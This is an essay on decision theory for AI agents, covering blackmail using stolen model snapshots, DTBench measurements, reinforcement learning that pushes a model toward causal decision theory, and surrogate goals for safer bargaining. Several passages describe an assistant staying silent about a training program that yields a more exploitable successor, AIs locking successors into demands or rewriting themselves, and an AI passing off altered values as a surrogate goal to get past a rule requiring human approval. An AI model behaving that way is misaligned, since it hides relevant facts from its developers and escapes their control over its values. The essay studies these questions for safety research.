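UDT faces a further difficulty when agents have limited time to think. It defers to the agent's prior, which may be nearly arbitrary if the agent has barely started thinking. Demski and his co-authors would like such an agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a biased-coin version of counterfactual mugging. You see some practice tosses, and then the predictor tosses the coin once more. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, provided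 he thinks you would have paid on heads.

If the predictor considers only what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If he averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. So an agent should respond to evidence to the extent that the predictor takes that evidence into account. Nobody has yet shown how to get this behavior from an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own computations.

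### Repair by philosophy

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), would have preferred the seed AI to solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, rather than by reasoning through whatever decision theory it already has. Any theory that people write down may have a flaw that other agents can exploit. He would therefore use superhuman amounts of computation to look for such flaws before using much computation to act on any one theory.

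Dai sees a serious risk that an AI might do the philosophy badly. He worries more about it making a subtler mistake than about it settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT. For example, it might lose a commitment race by simulating a rival for too long, which gives the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.

Yudkowsky argued in 2012 against having an AI answer philosophical questions that its designers can't answer. He thought these questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and that anyone who did know could probably get the answer with little computing power. He therefore doubted that a programmer could have a program that would solve the problem of free will but needed a thousand years of processor time to do it.

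This is a good reason not to trust any particular program that is supposed to do philosophy. But it doesn't give the designers a decision theory to install instead, and LDT still has no general account of its counterfactuals. The participant who compared decision theories to values suggested, as a compromise, that AIs avoid actions that depend on decision theories people might reject on reflection, while helping people think the subject through.

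A strict CDT agent might not allow itself to reflect freely, because deciding to think about philosophy and install its conclusions has causal consequences. Suppose an agent in Retro Blackmail is sure that the virus will come, and thinks there is a 20% chance that reflection would convert it to LDT and that it would then refuse to pay. Refusing costs $50 million more than paying, so the agent calculates that reflection has an expected cost of 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. It would therefore prefer to limit its reflection to other topics and leave its treatment of old snapshots unchanged.

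Reflection can therefore repair an agent only if its decision theory doesn't control what the agent may reconsider. People are like this. Spohn defended taking both boxes for decades and then changed his mind, presumably without first calculating whether that would benefit him. An AI that learned from human writing how to argue might be like this too.

Even if an agent converts to LDT, it may do so too late to deter anyone. A researcher might be able to predict from the agent's old code how it would act under CDT and under LDT, but not which theory it will favour after months of argument. He would then base his threat on a guess, which would be the same whichever theory the agent chose. An undecided agent therefore gains nothing by becoming one that refuses his threat. It does better to adopt a version of LDT that makes an exception for people who studied it before it decided. The result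 resembles Son-of-CDT's cutoff, although the agent never reasoned causally.

If the researcher can foresee the whole course of the agent's reflection, converting to logical decision theory protects the agent completely. The agent therefore benefits most from philosophical reflection when its reasoning is predictable from the start.

There is little evidence about how well AIs would do this kind of philosophy. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about its specialty, agreements that make failed bargaining less harmful, even when given plenty of context. It calls this finding anecdotal and says the models do help with some tasks.

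### Views that models pick up in training

Researchers can measure how current language models answer questions about decision theory. The main tool is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that dates from 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 questions. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box.

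Models that do better on the factual questions tend to give answers less favorable to CDT. The correlation was about 0.8 across all the models compared, 0.55 for OpenAI's models, and 0.97 for the Claude models. But how unfavorable the Claude flagships' answers are to CDT correlates just as strongly with their release dates, so the shift could have come from greater capability or from some other change in Anthropic's training.

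A model's general ability predicted its attitude towards evidential decision theory even after the researchers grouped questions about the same scenario and allowed for how well the model understood that scenario. This counts against the suggestion that all models lean equally towards the theory and the better ones just apply that preference more consistently. Other people suspect that newer models were trained on more text from LessWrong, or that some companies train their models on Claude's answers.

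Models also tend to prefer LDT when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll, every major model took one box. The pollster suggests that the training data may have presented this as the right answer, and acknowledges that a proper test would need thousands of runs.

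If these answers described how the models make decisions, the argument about snapshots would not apply to them. An LDT agent accepts the patch in Retro Blackmail. An evidential agent usually would too, because its acceptance is evidence that the predicted instance also accepted. DTBench mostly fails to distinguish these two theories, but this conclusion doesn't depend on telling them apart.

An evidential agent can lose this protection by learning too much about itself. The Kimi researchers explain this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two copies of a model cooperate with the same probability. While the model doesn't know this probability, its own choice is evidence about what its copy will do. Once it has measured the probability exactly, its choice provides no further evidence, so evidential reasoning favors defecting.

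In this version of the game, each copy scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other scores −1. Evidential reasoning then favours cooperation only if uncertainty about the copies' shared probability of cooperating accounts for more than half the variance of the model's choice. If the model considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the share is (1/12) ÷ (1/4), or one-third, which is too low. Similarly, a model that had run its old code thousands of times to see how often it accepted the patch might start treating the researcher's prediction as fixed.

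The stated opinions may also be shallow. In one test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked normally, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box, so the model's first answer seems to reflect deference to philosophers more than the theory it says is correct.

Training can change these views without anyone intending it. The Kimi researchers had the model play the game above many times, retold as stories about things like rival market stalls. They sampled 16 attempts at each prompt, scored each by how it would do on average against the others, and reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

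Suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time. In a large group, an attempt that cooperates scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and one that defects scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defecting scores 1 point more whatever the rate of cooperation, so training reinforces it. But the average score across all attempts equals the rate of cooperation, so it falls from 0.9 towards 0 as the model learns to defect. The method makes the model worse at the game because it evaluates each attempt with the rest of the group held fixed, as a CDT agent holds its copy's choice fixed.

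After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. None of the training prompts used words such as "prisoner", "twin" or "decision theory", though the model usually recognised the game.

The result fits a theorem that Bell and colleagues proved in 2021. The theorem covers a class of reinforcement learners whose rewards depend on their general policy as well as on the particular action they take. If these learners explore enough, any behavior they settle on is characteristic of CDT.

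The Kimi researchers doubt that any company would train a model on games this close to the textbook case. They expect ordinary multi-agent training to have a weaker and noisier effect, though companies may do far more of it. They also think developers might easily reverse the effect. More capable models have so far shown less preference for causal decision theory, so other influences have probably been stronger.

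Training could bring the weakness back into a line of agents that had partly escaped it. A program with a 7am cutoff would never knowingly give its successor a later one. But suppose it trains a successor at noon by a method that happens to reward defecting against copies, and the successor turns out to be an ordinary causal reasoner. If people scanned the older program at 8am and can predict the successor from that scan, the successor will pay them, though the older program would have refused. If the successor first rewrites itself at 1pm, its descendants will have a 1pm cutoff.

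The older program could prevent this only if it noticed what the training was doing and thought it worth stopping. In a similar situation from a DTBench question, a programmer named Alice asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a machine learning program she has written. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with evidential decision theory, and the question is whether it must warn her.

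Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, according to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the model's documentation. DTBench counts "no" as the answer that favours CDT. The commenter thinks such questions make models look more sympathetic to CDT than they are, because a model can answer "no" without agreeing with CDT. If so, a model that rejects CDT could still help to build a causal successor and see no duty to mention it.

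## Making an AI resistant to threats before its first adversary

A CDT agent declines the patch in Retro Blackmail because its original code already exists. The people still writing that code can change what the researcher will later copy. If they follow CDT themselves, they should write a program that predictably refuses to pay. It would lose them $3 million on average if the researcher mistakenly attacks 2% of refusers, while a program that pays would lose them $100 million. A paying program that was already running would still turn down the same change.

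So a developer doesn't have to accept LDT to build in resistance. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a similar shift of viewpoint in "program games", where Alice and Bob each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Alice can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting anything else. Ordinary game theory can show this, because the players are the designers. The arrangement is fragile because the two programs must be identical. A more robust program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Conitzer and Oesterheld admit that this approach sidesteps the question of how the program itself should reason, but suggest that it may suit people, who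 are in the designers' position.

The advantage lasts until somebody takes a useful copy, which may happen long before anyone makes a demand. Training a large model produces many intermediate versions, and if the developer adds resistance only at the end, a thief could already have taken one of them. But the thief would have to predict what people will do to the model next, and the weights don't contain their plans.

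### When the threatener predicts the developer

A threatener can make the same kind of threat one step earlier, before the engineers write the program. Suppose he studies the engineers on Monday, concludes that they will write a program that pays, and sets a machine to release the virus on Friday unless he receives $100 million. The engineers write the program on Wednesday. Nothing they write can change what he concluded on Monday, so if they reason causally, they treat his threat as fixed and write a program that pays him. They are in the same position as the agent at 7am. Their employer could have hired different engineers, but someone might have predicted the employer's choice too.

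The developer's position therefore makes the cutoff earlier but doesn't remove it. An earlier cutoff does make the threatener's work harder. He has to predict people without any code to run, choose a target that doesn't exist yet, and make sure the finished program can't change his mind. If it could, the engineers would again have a causal reason to write a program that refuses to give in.

With the virus figures, he earns $97.5 million per threat on average if reading the code makes him right about 99% of the targets he threatens. If he can predict engineers with only 70% accuracy, his average falls to $25 million.

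He might not need to know anything about these particular engineers. If 90% of AI companies build programs that pay, he can threaten any of them and usually get paid. The companies could stop him only by changing together, for example by adopting a common standard.

The regress becomes more worrying as AI systems do more of the design work. A thief can copy and run the software that does the designing. If that software reasons causally, he can predict what it will build, just as he can predict what a CDT agent will become. Keeping people involved in the choice offers some protection because they are hard to predict.

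### A rule of refusal or an updateless theory

The simplest option is to install a fixed rule of refusing responsive threats. The rule works against threateners who know about it, believe the AI will follow it, and care whether the AI gives in. A developer could publish the rule in a specification, and anyone with the weights could test whether the model obeys it.

The AI has to recognise responsive threats, and an adversary with a copy of the AI can search for a wording that it fails to recognise. The AI may also mistake a hard bargain for extortion and reject a deal it should have accepted. If two AIs define extortion slightly differently, each may treat the other's reasonable demand as an attack.

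Developers might want to keep the power to suspend the rule. But if the AI can pay with its owners' permission, the blackmailer can send his letter to the owners, and the rule will hold only if they refuse to give permission.

With an updateless decision theory, developers would not have to define threats in advance, because the AI would work out which policy was best. The AI would still pay the researcher unless it treated predictions based on its original code as depending on its policy, and its choices would be only as good as its prior. The approach also depends on threateners being able to work out the AI's policy, which may be harder than checking a fixed rule. It is also unclear how to build such an AI. Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on designing AI agents that implement a theory such as evidential decision theory.

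### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a harmless extra goal that a developer gives an AI so that threateners can target it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the extra goal "meaningless" and compares it to a honeypot. The goal could be as arbitrary as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size.

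*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice wants Bob's business to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against it. Bob has told his AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the AI refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

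In the virus case, the researcher could threaten to burn $150 million of his own money, which is what a refusal already costs him. The owner's losses would then be:

| | AI pays | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher threatens to release the virus | $100 million | $150 million |
| Researcher threatens to burn his money | $100 million | 0 |

An AI that pays 90% of the time loses $105 million on average to the first threat and $90 million to the second. An AI that always pays loses $100 million to either. A surrogate goal therefore protects the owner from threats that somebody carries out, but it doesn't reduce the money that a CDT agent hands over, which the AI can save only by refusing to pay.

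A CDT agent also would not give itself a surrogate goal for dealing with people who have its old code, because it would treat the kind of threat they make as fixed. If they threatened to release the virus, the goal would make no difference, and if they threatened to burn money, the goal would make the agent pay $100 million to prevent something it doesn't now care about. A threatener who foresees that the agent won't adopt the goal will threaten to release the virus, since the agent wouldn't pay to stop him burning money. A developer who acts before anyone has a copy of the code can install the goal for causal reasons, just as with refusal.

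A threatener has to know about the surrogate goal, trust that the AI will respond to it, and have a reason to target it. If the AI treats both threats alike, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests, but that would change how it treats people who haven't noticed the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expresses the incentive as a ratio α. The AI is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. At α = 1.1, threatening to burn $100 has the same effect as threatening to spend $110 on advertisements. A threatener who worries that the surrogate goal might be a bluff may want a higher ratio.

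The developer can easily misjudge how attractive to make the surrogate threat, because the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information among the main obstacles. The threatener goes back to the ordinary threat if the surrogate one isn't attractive enough, and he gains bargaining power if it is too attractive.

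*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the second problem with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Let T be the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat, C his cost of doing so, and α (here a different quantity) how credible the threat is. The payment R that maximises

(αT − R) × (αC + R)

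is α(T − C)/2. With a fully credible threat, T at $150 million and C at $50 million, the target pays $50 million. If the surrogate goal lowers the threatener's cost to $30 million, the payment rises to $60 million. The target loses an extra $10 million in every successful negotiation in exchange for less damage when one fails.

### Changes that leave nobody worse off

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. In DiGiovanni's formal version, a transformation f qualifies if, for every set of strategies p under consideration, all the parties do at least as well with f(p) as with p. Another safe Pareto improvement is an agreement to make the same demands but, if talks fail, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

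*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs such improvements with "token games". Its example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and her a payoff of 0. She never concedes by choice, because swerving is always better for her. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement that each will secretly write down "dare" or "swerve" and then act as the agreement specifies.

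| What they choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves and the first pays her 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots. A 5/12 chance of crashing, with both swerving otherwise, gives each of them −2 on average. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is the same as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players will choose as they would have without the agreement, and neither has to say in advance who would have won.

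The players have to sign before either has committed herself to dare. A researcher who has already released his virus can no longer agree to give up that option. The new arrangement is also "safe" only relative to the original strategies. Oesterheld has pointed out that this doesn't explain why the parties would choose the improvement over some third option. A target might prefer to refuse all threats, for example, though this would leave the threatener worse off.

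The Center on Long-Term Risk studies these arrangements because it expects that powerful AIs may be able to make commitments that others can verify. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand, leaving two successors that can't back down from claims totaling 120%. Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI might expect a rival who saw this promise to exploit it by demanding more, and so stick with its unconditional demand.

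Timing matters even for surrogate goals. If a developer plans to install one next year but commits its AI to aggressive demands today, the developer has little to fear from those demands, because it expects any threats that people carry out to fall on the surrogate, which it doesn't care about. Other parties can foresee this and refuse to direct their threats at the surrogate. If the AI has the surrogate goal first, it sets its demands while caring about the threats they will provoke. For this reason, DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if developers install them before making any other bargaining commitments.

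This condition's strictness depends on what other parties would insist on. They might require only that an AI not demand more because they cooperate with the arrangement, or they might require that it demand the same as if it had known beforehand that they wouldn't cooperate. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% had it expected no cooperation, meets the first requirement but not the second. DiGiovanni hasn't settled whether the second is necessary. If it is, developers would need to install surrogate goals early.

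A sensible safety rule could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could never adopt one. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible, and thinks it would add very little risk. The risk depends on how well developers can define a surrogate goal, since an AI that wanted different values for other reasons might try to describe them as one.

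### Can training install any of this?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread rumours about him or to burn its own cash. They asked each model for 20 responses per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat.

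Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked badly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and answered the translation in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Training a model on suitable responses worked about as well as the three-step method.

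The methods had side effects of different sizes. One worry was that an AI might start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 further scenarios, people burned money for reasons other than threats, so the new goal should not have changed the models' behavior. The three-step method changed it by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models and more than 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first.

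These results show that developers could install the behavior in models from 2023 and 2024, which are now far behind the best systems. Nobody in the experiments had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The three-step method also relies on code outside the model, so a thief who took only the weights wouldn't find that code and might still make ordinary threats.

The preliminary tests suggest that models don't reliably follow a sensible rule about threats by default. Some tended never to give in. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as to a real one. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to the prompts before they could test surrogate goals.

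Reinforcement learning could make it harder to get an AI to refuse threats. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate each action's value from the rewards it has brought and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They had in mind cases where other people respond to a learner's general policy. For instance, drivers who know that self-driving cars are timid may cut them off more often.

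In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner takes one box with probability x, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box brings an average reward of 10x, and taking both brings 10x + 5. Because taking both averages 5 more at every x, the learner does it more and more often. But its overall average reward is 5 + 5x, which falls from 10 to 5 as x falls from 1 to 0.

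In 2021 Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner takes under it has the highest expected reward given that the learner has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action it values most. Some learners never settle on a policy, and the theorem doesn't cover them or methods that don't learn by estimating the values of actions.

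The paper doesn't discuss blackmail, but its theorem applies to it. Each time a demand arrives, the learner does better by paying than by refusing. If the researcher reads the learner's policy but occasionally threatens refusers by mistake, demands keep arriving, and the learner can settle only on paying. If he never made such mistakes, a learner that refused might stop receiving demands. The theorem doesn't rule out refusal in that case, because it covers only situations that keep recurring.

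A method that scored whole policies, including the days on which no threat came, would favour refusal. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several learning methods that produce behaviour like an evidential agent's, and hope that later work will show whether these methods are feasible in complicated, asymmetric situations. In the 2026 experiment on Kimi, a different training method also pushed the model towards defecting against copies, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to the learners in the 2021 proof. Developers could instead train a model directly on examples of refusal, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with surrogate goals. They would then have to check that later reinforcement learning didn't undo this training.

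### Acting early or waiting

One reason to wait is that AI systems may eventually do this research better than people can. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld accepted this for well-defined technical problems, such as finding better algorithms for computing equilibria. He thinks his own questions are more conceptual, so nobody can simply specify them and wait for the right answer. He also pointed out that an agent can respond extremely well to its surroundings and still end up in a situation that is bad for everyone and that no party can improve alone. Cohen's hope that a capable AI would repair itself before it had rivals faces a similar difficulty, because a CDT agent sees nothing to repair in how it treats old snapshots.

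Acting early is risky because people understand these mechanisms poorly, and a bad rule that nobody can revoke could be worse than no rule. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, so he mainly asks developers to avoid ruling them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for hasty commitments and to write a pitch for technical staff at AI companies, without pushing for expensive changes to training. It acknowledges that its efforts could backfire by delaying commitments that would have helped.

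Keeping options open is reasonable for surrogate goals but works poorly for refusing threats, because a threatener who thinks that an AI or its developer may still give in has less reason to hold back. Developers who wait to find out whether refusing is wise therefore lose some of the benefits of a firm refusal in the meantime.

The risk of waiting depends on who will make later changes to the AI. As long as people retrain the models, old weights reveal little about the result, and a developer who waits a year may lose little. Waiting becomes riskier once an AI predictably follows CDT and chooses its own rewrites. Developers therefore need to make such an AI resistant to threats before they let it rewrite itself or a thief can copy it, whichever comes first. Until then, they can guard early versions and test whether resistance survives further training. They don't yet need to commit an AI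 permanently to a definition of a threat that they may come to regret.
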